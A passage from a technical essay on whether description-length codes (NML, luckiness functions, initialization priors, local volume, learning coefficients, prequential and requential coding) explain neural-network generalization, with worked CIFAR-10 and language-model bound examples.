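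Real networks come close enough to this condition. Zhang and colleagues' classifier fitted all 50,000 random labels. Once a network classifies every image correctly, multiplying the weights of its last layer by a large enough number brings the probability it assigns to the whole list as close to 1 as we like. One successful run doesn't show that the class can fit every list, but even if it could fit only one in a thousand, log₂ S would fall by at most about 10 bits. In that case, the random list in the experiment would have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one the class could fit.

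The regret criterion fails here because the best network in hindsight can encode any list of labels in almost no bits. Regret therefore almost equals codelength, and minimizing the worst codelength gives the uniform code. Other codes are nearly as good in the worst case and far better on the true labels. For example, Blier and Ollivier's switching version of the prequential code takes at most a few dozen bits more than the uniform code on any list, and it encoded the true CIFAR-10 labels in 34.6 kbits. The uniform code still ranks first under the worst-case rule, which doesn't count the 131 kbits that the switching code saves on the true labels.

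In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) accept that NML isn't always the best choice in practice. They describe newer codes that are much shorter than NML on some special sequences and only slightly longer on the rest. For deep learning, they appeal to flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on a prior over weights. The worst-case criterion is also optional. Minimum message length, an older relative of MDL, minimizes the expected codelength instead, but the expectation requires a subjective prior.

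### Luckiness functions

The modern form of NML includes a luckiness function v, which gives each weight setting θ a nonnegative number. The code replaces max_θ P_θ(y) with max_θ P_θ(y)v(θ), again divided by its sum over all lists. Statisticians needed this because S is infinite for many ordinary classes, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos explain that v determines the data on which one will be "lucky" and do well with a small sample. A large v(θ) need not express a belief that θ is true, and v need not add up to 1 as a prior must. They acknowledge that the user has to choose v and that the choice "often contains a subjective element".

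They also suggest two defaults, but neither helps with networks that can fit any labels. If S is finite with a constant v and the user has no clear preference, they usually recommend keeping v constant. S is always finite for a finite list of labels, so this default again gives the uniform code. The other default, for infinite S, sets aside the first m examples and sets v(θ) to the probability that θ assigns to their labels. A network that can memorize can fit those m labels along with any labels that follow, so each remaining label still takes log₂ K bits.

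Other luckiness functions allow compression, but they allow almost any kind. Suppose we pick any 2^20,000 lists of CIFAR-10 labels and set v = 1 for networks that predict one of these lists with near certainty, and v = 2^(20,000 − 166,096) for all other networks. The normalizing sum is then at most about 2 · 2^20,000. Each chosen list takes about 20,001 bits, and every other list takes at most about 166,097, one more than under the uniform code. Worst-case regret rises by only one bit, so it hardly limits which lists can have short codes.

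A more natural choice would favour small weights, but then choosing v means deciding what counts as small. Suppose v is either the Gaussian of width 0.1 or the Laplace function of scale 0.1. Suppose also that, under both choices, network A from the earlier example is the best for one list of labels and network B is the best for another, and that they fit their lists equally well. B's list then takes fewer bits than A's under the Gaussian, and more under the Laplace function. The differences are the same as in the two-part codes, because dividing by the sum affects both lists equally.

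### Smaller classes

We can also leave some networks out instead of weighting them. If every network in a class predicts with near certainty, S is roughly the number of lists of labels that the class can fit. If the class can fit 2^45,000 lists, the code therefore uses about 45,000 bits for each of them. It compresses the true labels only if they are one of those lists.

Grünwald and Roos object to cutting off the parameters at fixed limits because it is unclear where the limits should be. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026) extends NML to models that aren't smooth, but its theorem still assumes a restricted set of parameters. The usual alternative is a series of increasingly large classes, in which Alice first tells Bob which class she is using. Grünwald concedes that MDL has no precise guidelines for dividing hypotheses into classes, and that equally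 justified divisions can lead to different conclusions in small samples. A enters the series long before B if each class allows more nonzero weights than the one before, but after B if each class allows a larger sum of squared weights.

Training can also restrict the class, since it may not find the best-fitting network. Grünwald's adjustment for this case replaces max_θ P_θ(y) with the probability that y receives from the network actually found by training on y. Let T(y) be the number of bits that this network needs for y. The adjusted sum S′ adds up 2^(−T(y)) over all lists. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

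log₂ S′ ≥ n·log₂ K − (average of T over random labels).

The true labels take T(true) + log₂ S′ bits, so the saving over the uniform code is at most the average of T over random labels minus T(true). If training drives the loss to zero on both random and true labels, the saving is zero. To save 100,000 bits on CIFAR-10, the loss after training would have to be at least 2 bits per label higher on random labels than on true ones. Stopping early or penalizing large weights could create this gap, but the codelength would then depend on when training stops or how strong the penalty is.

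### Predicting one label at a time

Predictive NML (pNML) applies the worst-case rule to a single new label instead of a whole list. Given a training set and a new input, we add the input with one possible label, find the network that best fits the enlarged set, and record the probability it gives to that label. We repeat this for each possible label and divide the results by their sum. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) gives the regret as the logarithm of this sum. If the networks can memorize any label, all the probabilities are close to 1 before the division, and pNML gives each of the K possible labels a probability of about 1/K.

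Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, avoided this by limiting how far the network could change. They first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Then, for each test image and each of the ten labels, they briefly trained only the last block and final layer, which together have 37,504 weights. Test accuracy barely changed, from 91.83% for the original network to 91.84%, but the average loss fell by 14%, mainly because pNML made fewer confident mistakes.

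In another experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Every network fitted its training labels perfectly. The average regret on test images was 0.49 with true labels, 0.81 when a fifth of the labels were random, and 0.89 when all were random. These figures use base-10 logarithms, so the maximum for ten labels is 1. So the regret distinguishes true labels from random ones, which NML for the whole training set can't do.

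The size of this difference depends on how much extra training the researchers allow. For any training set, the regret is zero with no extra training, because the ten probabilities come from one network and add up to 1, and it approaches 1 with enough training to memorize any label. The measured values lie in between because Bibas and colleagues updated only the last layers, for six passes through the data at a chosen learning rate. They also applied the worst-case rule again to combine versions that update different numbers of layers, but this still requires choosing which versions to include.

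Later methods restrict the updates further. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses a formula to derive the regret of a single layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses this form of pNML to flag unreliable predictions, updating only the last layer. In a code for the training labels, the other, fixed layers would be side information, so Bob would already have much of what the network had learned from the labels before Alice sent him any.

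## Do architecture, initialization and training supply a natural code?

Worst-case regret leads to the uniform code because it treats all lists of labels alike. Neural networks don't treat them alike, even before training. A computer draws the starting weights at random from a distribution that engineers have chosen, and with those weights the network already computes some function. Certain functions turn up far more often than others. If P(f) is the probability that random starting weights compute the function f, the corresponding code gives f

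L(f) = −log₂ P(f)

bits. Alice and Bob don't have to design this code, because they already share the architecture and the rule for drawing the weights.

### From weights to functions

An architecture maps each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. As in the earlier code for functions, P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that compute f, so rescaled or reordered copies of a network share one codeword.

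Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both weights come from the same normal distribution with mean 0.

| Starting weights | Function | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 if either input is 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Both negative | Always 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | Copies x₁ | 1/8 | 3 |
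| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1 only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | 1/8 | 3 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | Copies x₂ | 1/8 | 3 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1 only if x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 | 1/8 | 3 |

Suppose a unit with input bits x₁ and x₂ outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and its weights are drawn independently from zero-mean Gaussians. A function that the unit computes with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits. The unit can compute only six of the 16 functions of two bits. The other ten, including "1 only if both inputs are 1", have probability 0 and therefore no codeword. Widening both weight distributions by the same factor does not change the code lengths, because only the signs and relative sizes of the weights affect the output. But if the distribution for w₂ is ten times as wide as the one for w₁, copying x₂ takes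 2.1 bits and copying x₁ takes 6.0.

### Random networks and Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured P(f) for functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a list of 128 output bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons, enough to compute any of these functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. A function that appears only once gets an estimated probability of one in 100 million, or about 27 bits, so counting can't measure codelengths longer than that.

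They measured complexity separately by listing the inputs in increasing binary order and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure to the 128 outputs. This measure is related to file compression methods and is low for strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. Low-complexity functions were exponentially more likely to appear than high-complexity ones.

Earlier studies had found the same preference, but they couldn't easily test whether it causes generalization, because in ReLU networks it hardly changes with the spread of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues used tanh neurons, whose output is an S-shaped function of their input. In a deep tanh network, a wider spread leads to a chaotic regime, in which similar inputs produce nearly unrelated outputs, and the preference for simple functions weakens. They compared networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 with networks whose starting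 weights had a spread of 8. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

On simple targets, the networks of width 8 generalized much worse than those of width 1. On very complex targets, both generalized badly. The networks of width 1 typically learned a function simpler than the target, while those of width 8 typically learned a more complex one. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training labels did no better than guessing.

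The code for width 8 still strongly favours simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, so they take about 45 bits instead of 128. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so P(f) has to fall as 2^(−K) to keep complex functions from dominating. With width 1 it does, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. A small change in how fast P(f) falls with complexity can therefore have a large effect on generalization.

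This explanation assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion to P(f) among those that fit the labels. To test this, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit a random training set. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks across both widths and several targets and training set sizes.

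The total prior probability P(S) of all functions that fit the training set also gives the training labels a codelength of −log₂ P(S). A PAC-Bayes bound limits test error to about −ln P(S)/m for m training labels. If 64 binary labels take 20 bits, the bound is about 22%. If they take 64 bits, as they would without a network, the bound is 69%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

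The researchers repeated part of the experiment with images. They trained networks with hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error again rose when the starting weights were drawn from a wider distribution and when the networks had more layers. The researchers could not compute the predicted distribution for networks this large, so the evidence for the same mechanism is an analogy with the smaller networks.

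### Simple by which measure?

L(f) doesn't depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure. If "simple" meant only "has a high P(f)", random networks would favour simple functions by definition. The finding is informative because simplicity is measured separately, but that second measure also has to be chosen, and its value can depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. For example, the function that copies the first of the seven bits gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones when the inputs are in increasing order, but a string that looks random when they are scrambled, even though the order has no effect on P(f).

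In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) review evidence that the choice of complexity measure makes little difference for Boolean functions. The Lempel-Ziv measure correlates well with the number of operations in a logical formula for the function and with measures of how easily small changes to the input alter the output. That agreement is reassuring, although all these measures use the same seven input bits as the network. For the image experiments, they switched to an estimate of how densely the boundaries between categories are packed. They knew of no comparison of complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

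The earlier version also proves that at the chaotic extreme, where the depth, the layer width and the spread of the starting weights all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent and every function is equally likely. Each Boolean function then takes 128 bits, and the network's own code is the uniform code. Architecture and initialization always supply a code, but it isn't always useful, and Musat's result on random weights in looped transformers showed that it isn't generally universal.

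### The volume around a trained network

Counting functions is impractical for a language model, because random weights will practically never reproduce its behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability instead. They start from the trained weights and move in a straight line until the average KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones exceeds a set tolerance. The points reached this way in all directions form a neighbourhood A. Its local volume is the probability of A under the initialization distribution, μ₀.

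Bits-back coding turns this neighbourhood into a description length. If Alice draws weights uniformly from A and the prior is μ₀, the network takes

KL(Unif(A) ‖ μ₀)

bits. If μ₀ is uniform over a box, this is −log₂ of the fraction of the box that A fills. If μ₀ is Gaussian, weights far from zero also add bits. When Alice draws from the part of μ₀ that lies inside A, instead of uniformly, the divergence is exactly −log₂ of the local volume.

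Scherlis and Belrose estimate that Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, has a local volume of one in 10^(360 million) at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than the 992 million bits needed to write down the weights at 32 bits each.

The true figure may be much lower. The method picks random directions, finds the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in each, raises that distance to the power of the number of weights, and averages the results. Nearly all the volume lies in rare directions where the edge is very far away, so a typical sample misses those directions and underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore sample flat directions more often, using records that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. Their estimator is correct on average and rarely overshoots by a large factor,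 so they treat a larger estimate as a better one. They don't know how close even the improved estimates are to the true volume.

The Gaussian prior also affects the measured volume. Some inputs never matter, such as pixels that are blank in every test image, and the weights attached to them can take any value, so the neighbourhood has infinite volume under a uniform measure over all of weight space. The initialization distribution makes the volume finite, but how much each of these free directions contributes depends on that distribution.

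The volume also depends on the tolerance. Over a wide range of tolerances, making the tolerance four times as strict lowered the logarithm of the volume by about one bit per weight, or 31 million bits for Pythia 31M. Networks of the same size shift by about the same amount, so their ranking needn't change, but a comparison between networks of different sizes can depend on the tolerance.

To see whether local volume tracks generalization, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one of them by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned classifier still fitted its ordinary training images but generalized worse. At the end of training it had the smaller local volume, and so the longer description, as the description-length account predicts. But for much of training it had the larger volume. The order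 switched after about 30,000 steps, when its losses on the ordinary test images and on the poisoned images began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra objective at first only slowed its learning.

### What stays fixed as data accumulate

The two-part code that Urdshals and colleagues built is also based on volume. A predictive distribution takes log₂(Vol(W)/V(ε)) bits, where W is the allowed region of weight space and V(ε) is the volume of settings whose predictions are within ε of it. A theorem from singular learning theory states that for small ε

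V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. With ε proportional to 1/n, the code's excess over one based on the true distribution is

λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ ln n

bits, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the network can represent exactly.

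The prior over weights affects only the bounded term, as long as it doesn't favour or exclude any part of W too strongly. For example, a prior whose density is everywhere between half and twice the uniform density changes V(ε) by at most a factor of two, and the codelength by at most one bit, however many examples there are. Such a prior doesn't change the exponent λ, although λ depends on the architecture.

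At realistic sizes, the bounded term can be larger than the rest. Doubling the range allowed for each weight multiplies Vol(W) by 2^d for d weights and can add up to d bits, or 1.6 million for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The leading term was only about 1,560 bits in the earlier example with λ = 100. The bounded term can also determine which of two solutions has the shorter description. Suppose they fit equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 10, which contributes a difference of 156 bits at 50,000 examples. If their bounded terms differ by 1,000 bits in the other direction, the solution with the smaller λ has the shorter description only after 2^100 examples.

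### Learning coefficients and compression

To connect this theory with real networks, Urdshals and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, a version of λ for the region around one set of trained weights. They estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring the average rise in loss. They then compressed Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points in training, and compared the estimates with the compression results.

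The clearest results came from quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each saved model, the researchers found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over a large part of training. The linear fits, which leave out some of the saved models, had R² of at least 0.98.

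Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so the close fit may reflect a shared trend over time. The fit also differs somewhat from the theory. The researchers argue informally that each weight should need about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits, which means the logarithm of the number of values, rather than the number itself, should rise linearly with λ. With λ estimated in the hundreds and 6.9 billion weights, the formula also gives only about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, far too little to store a usable model. A loss increase of 0.5 may be too large for a formula meant for very small increases.

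Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave largely the expected results, but adding noise of a fixed size did not. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

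The estimates also depend on the temperature used in sampling. The value that theory recommends made them unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues used another and compare estimates only within one model across its training. They regard estimates in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks with millions or billions of weights. By contrast, the volume measured for Pythia 31M shrank with an exponent of about half the number of weights, or 15.5 million. Scherlis and Belrose, who measured it, suggest that the difference arises because they tracked changes in predictions instead of loss, or because their Gaussian prior cuts off flat directions. Two volume-based measures of similar networks thus differ by a factor of more than ten thousand in a quantity that is supposed not to depend on the prior.

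### The code that training induces

A code based only on initialization leaves out the optimizer's effects. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training samples weights exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit, and they show in a simple model that gradient descent doesn't sample this way. A code based on the whole training procedure would include the optimizer's effects.

Yang and colleagues define such a code. They hold the training images X fixed and let the labels Y vary as they would in the real world. Training then produces final weights θ with probability T(θ | X), and if training is deterministic, encoding the weights takes −log₂ T(θ | X) bits. For example, if four lists of labels are equally likely, and training leads to weights θ₁ from two of them and θ₂ from the other two, encoding either set of weights takes one bit, however many numbers it contains.

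Nobody can compute T for a real network, so the researchers bound this length using the prequential regret. The regret is the prequential codelength of the training labels minus the number of bits they take under the final network. The proof needs the condition

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels for someone who knows only the images, the training procedure and the final weights. By Bayes' rule, T(Y | X, θ) equals P(Y | X)/T(θ | X) for deterministic training, where P is the true distribution of labels. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

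regret ≥ −log₂ T(θ | X) + log₂ (P(Y | X) / Q_preq(Y | X)),

where Q_preq is the probability that the prequential code gives to the whole list. The average of the last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the average regret is at least the average description length of the weights. For training with random elements, bits-back coding gives a similar result.

The condition fails for a network that underfits, because the left side is then small. It also fails for a network that memorizes so thoroughly that the labels can be recovered from its weights, because the right side is close to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual example of a network that memorized random labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly.

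The bound may also be very loose for clean data. Deterministic training can't produce more variety in the weights than there is in the labels, so the average description length of the weights is at most the uncertainty about the labels given the images. If every photograph had one possible label, training would always end with the same weights, and describing them would take 0 bits. CIFAR-10's photographs are mostly unambiguous, yet the best plain prequential code described earlier took 45,000 bits for their labels. On such data, most of the regret comes from the KL divergence, rather than the length of the weights. The KL divergence measures how poorly the network predicted labels while it was still learning.

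Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it is vacuous for networks with no training errors. The proof has to encode how the examples were split into training and test sets. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits. With no training errors, those bits alone make the bound so loose that every test label could be wrong, however small the regret is.

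### Regret and generalization on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay, dropout rates and random seeds. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the loss gap and 0.08 with the error gap. Those two figures come from an earlier study by Kawaguchi and colleagues that used the same range of settings. The best alternative from that study, which combines information in the weights with information in the network's internal representations, had correlations of 0.84 with the loss gap and 0.72 with the error gap.

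A related quantity helps to explain the high correlation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines excess description length as the prequential codelength minus n times the final network's average loss on test data. The regret subtracts training loss instead. For the same run, therefore,

regret = excess description length + n · (test loss − training loss).

The regret's correlation with the generalization gap is weak evidence that networks generalize because their weights have short descriptions, since the gap is one of the two terms in the regret. The prequential code also scores each block of labels before the network trains on it, so the regret includes repeated measurements of performance on unseen examples. The regret is still useful in practice because it needs no separate test set.

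The 540 regrets also come from more than one code, because changing the weight decay or the dropout rate changes the training procedure and therefore T. Each network's weights get a length under the code its own procedure induces, so the experiment doesn't show whether any one of these codes would rank the networks by how well they generalize.

The two measures differ greatly on random labels. If a network memorizes 50,000 random labels in ten categories, its prequential codelength is at least about 166,000 bits. Its training loss is close to zero, so the regret is about as large as the codelength. The excess description length is close to zero if the network's predictions for unseen examples stay near uniform, because each new label then takes about as many bits after training as before. Unlike the regret, which includes everything the network learned about its training labels, excess description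 length includes only what helps predict new ones, and it can be negative if training makes those predictions worse.

Excess description length also depends on the training procedure. For example, a high learning rate might lead to a better final network but worse predictions during training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* calls this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because training procedures differ in how efficiently they learn from data, and recommends keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. The measure also depends on the starting weights. It is intended for fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on a specific task. The earlier model serves as side information, so labels it can already predict take few bits to encode.

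### A new name for inductive bias?

One objection to all of these codes is that they merely rename the learner's inductive bias. A function has a short codeword under P(f) exactly when the architecture favours it. Explaining a network's success by its short description then amounts to saying that it learned the sort of function such networks tend to learn, which could be just as true of a network that generalized badly.

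Defenders can reply that the code is fixed before anyone sees the labels and that researchers can measure it by sampling untrained networks to estimate P(f). They can then use P(f) to predict which functions training will find, and test the prediction. Mingard and colleagues changed the code by changing the starting weights, and generalization changed as their account predicted. Because P(f) doesn't depend on the labels, it can also serve as the prior in the Occam bound.

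The reply works best for P(f) on small networks, where sampling is reliable for the most common functions. For larger networks, the volume estimates have unknown errors, and researchers can only bound the lengths induced by training. The architecture alone also doesn't explain why the functions it favours suit real tasks. As the 2023 version of the Boolean study notes, if all 2^128 target functions are equally likely, every learner has an average error of 50% on unseen inputs, however strongly it prefers simple functions.

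The code was fixed before any particular training run, but its designers had already learned from similar data which codes lead to good generalization. Engineers kept the architectures and initialization widths that had worked well in earlier experiments, many of them on CIFAR-10 itself. A width of 8 also gives a valid code, but people avoid it because networks initialized that way learn badly.

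## What can a short codelength explain if the code was chosen?

The Occam bound holds for any code that Alice and Bob fix before they see the training data, however arbitrary the code is. But the bound limits only how much worse a network does on new examples than on the training set. It doesn't explain why a network with a short codeword fitted the training labels, and the dispute over the description-length account is mostly about whether codelength helps explain that.

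### The price of choosing a code

Suppose Alice and Bob can't agree on one code, so they list M codes in advance. Alice trains her network, finds the code on the list that describes it in the fewest bits, and begins her message with that code's position on the list. The codelength of a network h is then

L(h) = minⱼ Lⱼ(h) + log₂ M.

These lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. The terms of each code add up to at most 1, so the terms of all M codes add up to at most M, and the extra log₂ M bits divide that total by M. The Occam bound therefore applies even though Alice picked the code after training. Choosing among 1,000 codes adds about 10 bits, and choosing among a million adds about 20. For a 1,000-bit network and 50,000 examples, the extra 10 bits widen the margin by only 0.04 percentage points.

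Choosing a code from a list adds few enough bits to preserve the guarantee, but the ranking of networks can still depend on which codes are listed. Networks A and B from the earlier example swap ranks between a Gaussian and a Laplace prior. If Alice and Bob list both priors, each network can be encoded with the prior that gives it the shorter code, using one extra bit to record the choice. A then takes 780 bits and B takes 816, so A is simpler by 36 bits under this list.

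If the code was not chosen from a list, it could have been tailored to any network, so a list that allowed for it would need one code for every possible network. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a position on that list takes about 53 million bits, as many as writing out the weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses a version of this tailoring that philosophers call the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, someone defines a class that contains a single, perfectly fitting hypothesis, and points out that the class is as small as possible. The bound does not support this hypothesis, because it covers only classes fixed before the data were drawn.

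Researchers who try 20 priors and report the best bound should add log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to the codelength. Strictly, they should also count the priors they would have tried if the first 20 had given poor results, but few people could list those accurately.

### Functions on 19 points

A small example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows what the guarantee leaves out. The inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around, so that 18 + 1 = 0. An unknown function f has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and we want to predict f(0). The obvious guess is f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

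f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also matches all three observations, because the product is zero at each of those inputs, and it gives f₂(0) = 9. Multiplied out, f₂ is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. Ebtekar and colleagues compare three classes of functions that contain f₁, f₂ or both.

| Class | Form | Members | Bits to name a member | Members that fit | Predicted f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 8.5 | f₁ only | 0 |
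| Tailored cubic | x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 8.5 | f₂ only | 9 |
| Full cubic | a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀ | 130,321 | 17.0 | 19 functions | Any value |

Three labels have 19³ = 6,859 possible combinations. Each small class can fit 361 of them, so it would fit random labels with probability 1/19. The full cubic class can fit every combination in 19 ways, one for each possible value of f(0), so fitting the labels gives no information about f(0). If we choose the classes in advance, the two small ones limit overfitting equally well.

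The tailored class seems like cheating because its first two terms come from f₂, which came from the observations. We can correct for this by counting the bits needed to name the class. There are 361 such classes, one for each choice of a₃ and a₂, and together they contain every cubic. Naming the class takes 8.5 bits and naming a function in it takes another 8.5. The total is 17 bits, the same as for the full cubic class, so tailoring saves nothing.

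Someone who had listed only one class in advance, whether tailored or linear, would need no extra bits to encode the choice. We can't tell from the size of the classes which one will fit the next problem. If the true function is f₁, every member of the tailored class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because it differs from f₁ by a cubic, and a cubic can be zero at no more than three inputs. If the true function is f₂, the linear class does just as badly.

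A low degree is not always a good sign either. Ebtekar and colleagues also consider a step function f₃, which is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. A very short program computes it, but the best of all 130,321 cubics is the constant 0, which is wrong on nine inputs. They conclude that theory can protect a learner from overfitting or underfitting, but not both, unless the learner's inductive bias happens to suit the problem.

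### Compression bounds for language models

Bounds for real networks apply the same guarantee to a particular code. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) restricted training to a small set of directions in weight space, so that Alice had few numbers to send. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, the best earlier bounds came from rounding every weight to 4 bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds in *Requential Coding* (2026) with a code based on training.

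In requential coding, Alice has a teacher, a model trained on real text, which Bob never receives. Both have the same untrained student model. At each step, the student generates numbered batches of text from a shared random seed. Alice picks a batch by a rule that makes the chosen text as likely as if the teacher had written it, and sends Bob its number. Both then train the student on that batch, so their copies stay identical. If the teacher's distribution is Q and the student's is P, the number takes on average at most

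KL(Q ‖ P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q ‖ P)) + 5.21

bits. When the two models agree, almost any batch will do, and Alice sends only a few bits. A prequential code for the same text must also pay for all the unpredictable detail in it, which a random draw from the teacher avoids.

Alice couldn't carry out this procedure at full scale. A divergence of 10 bits requires searching about 1,000 batches, and each additional bit doubles that number. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the codelength by drawing batches directly from the teacher. This is enough because the bound requires only that the code exist.

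For a trained student, let

C = (L ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)) / D,

where L is the student's codelength and D is the number of real training tokens. The bound on the expected loss per token is then

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ depends on how much the losses vary. K is a list of 1,000 values for a constant used in calculating Σ. Qiu and colleagues can use whichever value gives the best bound because ln |K| pays for the choice, at the 10 bits calculated above for 1,000 options.

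On web text encoded with a vocabulary of 96 characters, the bound for a model with 247 million weights was 0.26 nats per character above its training loss. In a separate comparison, where every model was trained on 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Uniform guessing would give 4.56 nats. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with up to a billion weights on FineWeb, another collection of web text. At 20 tokens per weight, their bound was lower than the one from an idealized 4-bit code that assumed rounding did no damage.

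The guarantee is narrower than it may appear from these figures. It applies to the student after its predictions are mixed with a small share of uniform guessing, not to the teacher. It concerns how well the student would predict if the next token were drawn again in the same contexts from the training text, so it doesn't directly cover new documents.

Alice and Bob share the architecture, the student's initial weights, the training rule, the seed, the number of steps and the batch size, and L includes no bits for describing them. Qiu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate on a small model and used it for the larger ones without adding bits for the choice. The omission hardly matters at this scale. They report about 1 bit per weight for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 250 million bits for a 247-million-weight model. Choosing among 1,000 learning rates would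 add 10 bits. An 800,000-bit description of the whole training program would add 0.3% to the codelength and less than 0.001 nats to the bound.

Those bits identify the training program but don't account for the earlier experiments that led researchers to it. The guarantee holds without counting those experiments, as long as the program was fixed before the training text was drawn, but an explanation of why the program suits text has to include them.

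### Priors that have seen some of the data

The centre of the prior can affect a bound far more than tuning does. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,649,402 weights, suppose that the initial weights are typically 0.05 in size, that training moves each by about 0.0005, and that the prior and the distribution after training are both Gaussians of width 0.005. These figures are invented. Because the widths are equal, the divergence depends only on the distance between the centres. The margins below use the Occam formula with the divergence in place of L(h), and leave out a small logarithmic term.

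| Centre of the prior | Examples the bound can use | Divergence, bits | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50,000 | 119 million | Over 100 |
| Initial weights | 50,000 | 11,900 | 29 |
| Weights after training on half the data | 25,000 | 119 | 4.1 |
| The same, with no further training | 25,000 | 0 | 0.8 |

The third row assumes that training on the second half of the data moves the weights a tenth as far as the whole training run did. The bound can use only the second half, because the prior already depends on the first.

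All four bounds are valid, but they explain different amounts. Centring the prior on the initial weights uses no labels, since Bob can generate those weights from the seed. A short codelength then means that training found a good network close to its starting point, which is informative but doesn't explain why good networks lie so close. In the third row, Bob needs 25,000 labels before the message begins, and most of what the network learned from them is side information, which the codelength doesn't count. The last row describes an ordinary test on 25,000 held-out examples. Its bound is the tightest in the table, but that tightness doesn't depend on the network being simple, because the test would give the same margin for any network.

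Informed priors also help with bounds for language-model prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies such bounds for prompts optimized on a few labelled examples. It notes that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous, and that priors which capture structure in the data can tighten it. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for instance, a 20-token prompt takes 312 bits if all prompts are equally likely, and with 100 examples the margin exceeds 100 points. If a language model supplies the prior and gives the prompt 3 bits per token, the prompt takes 60 bits and the margin is 47 points. The difference comes from what the language model learned from other text.

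### What the bound justifies

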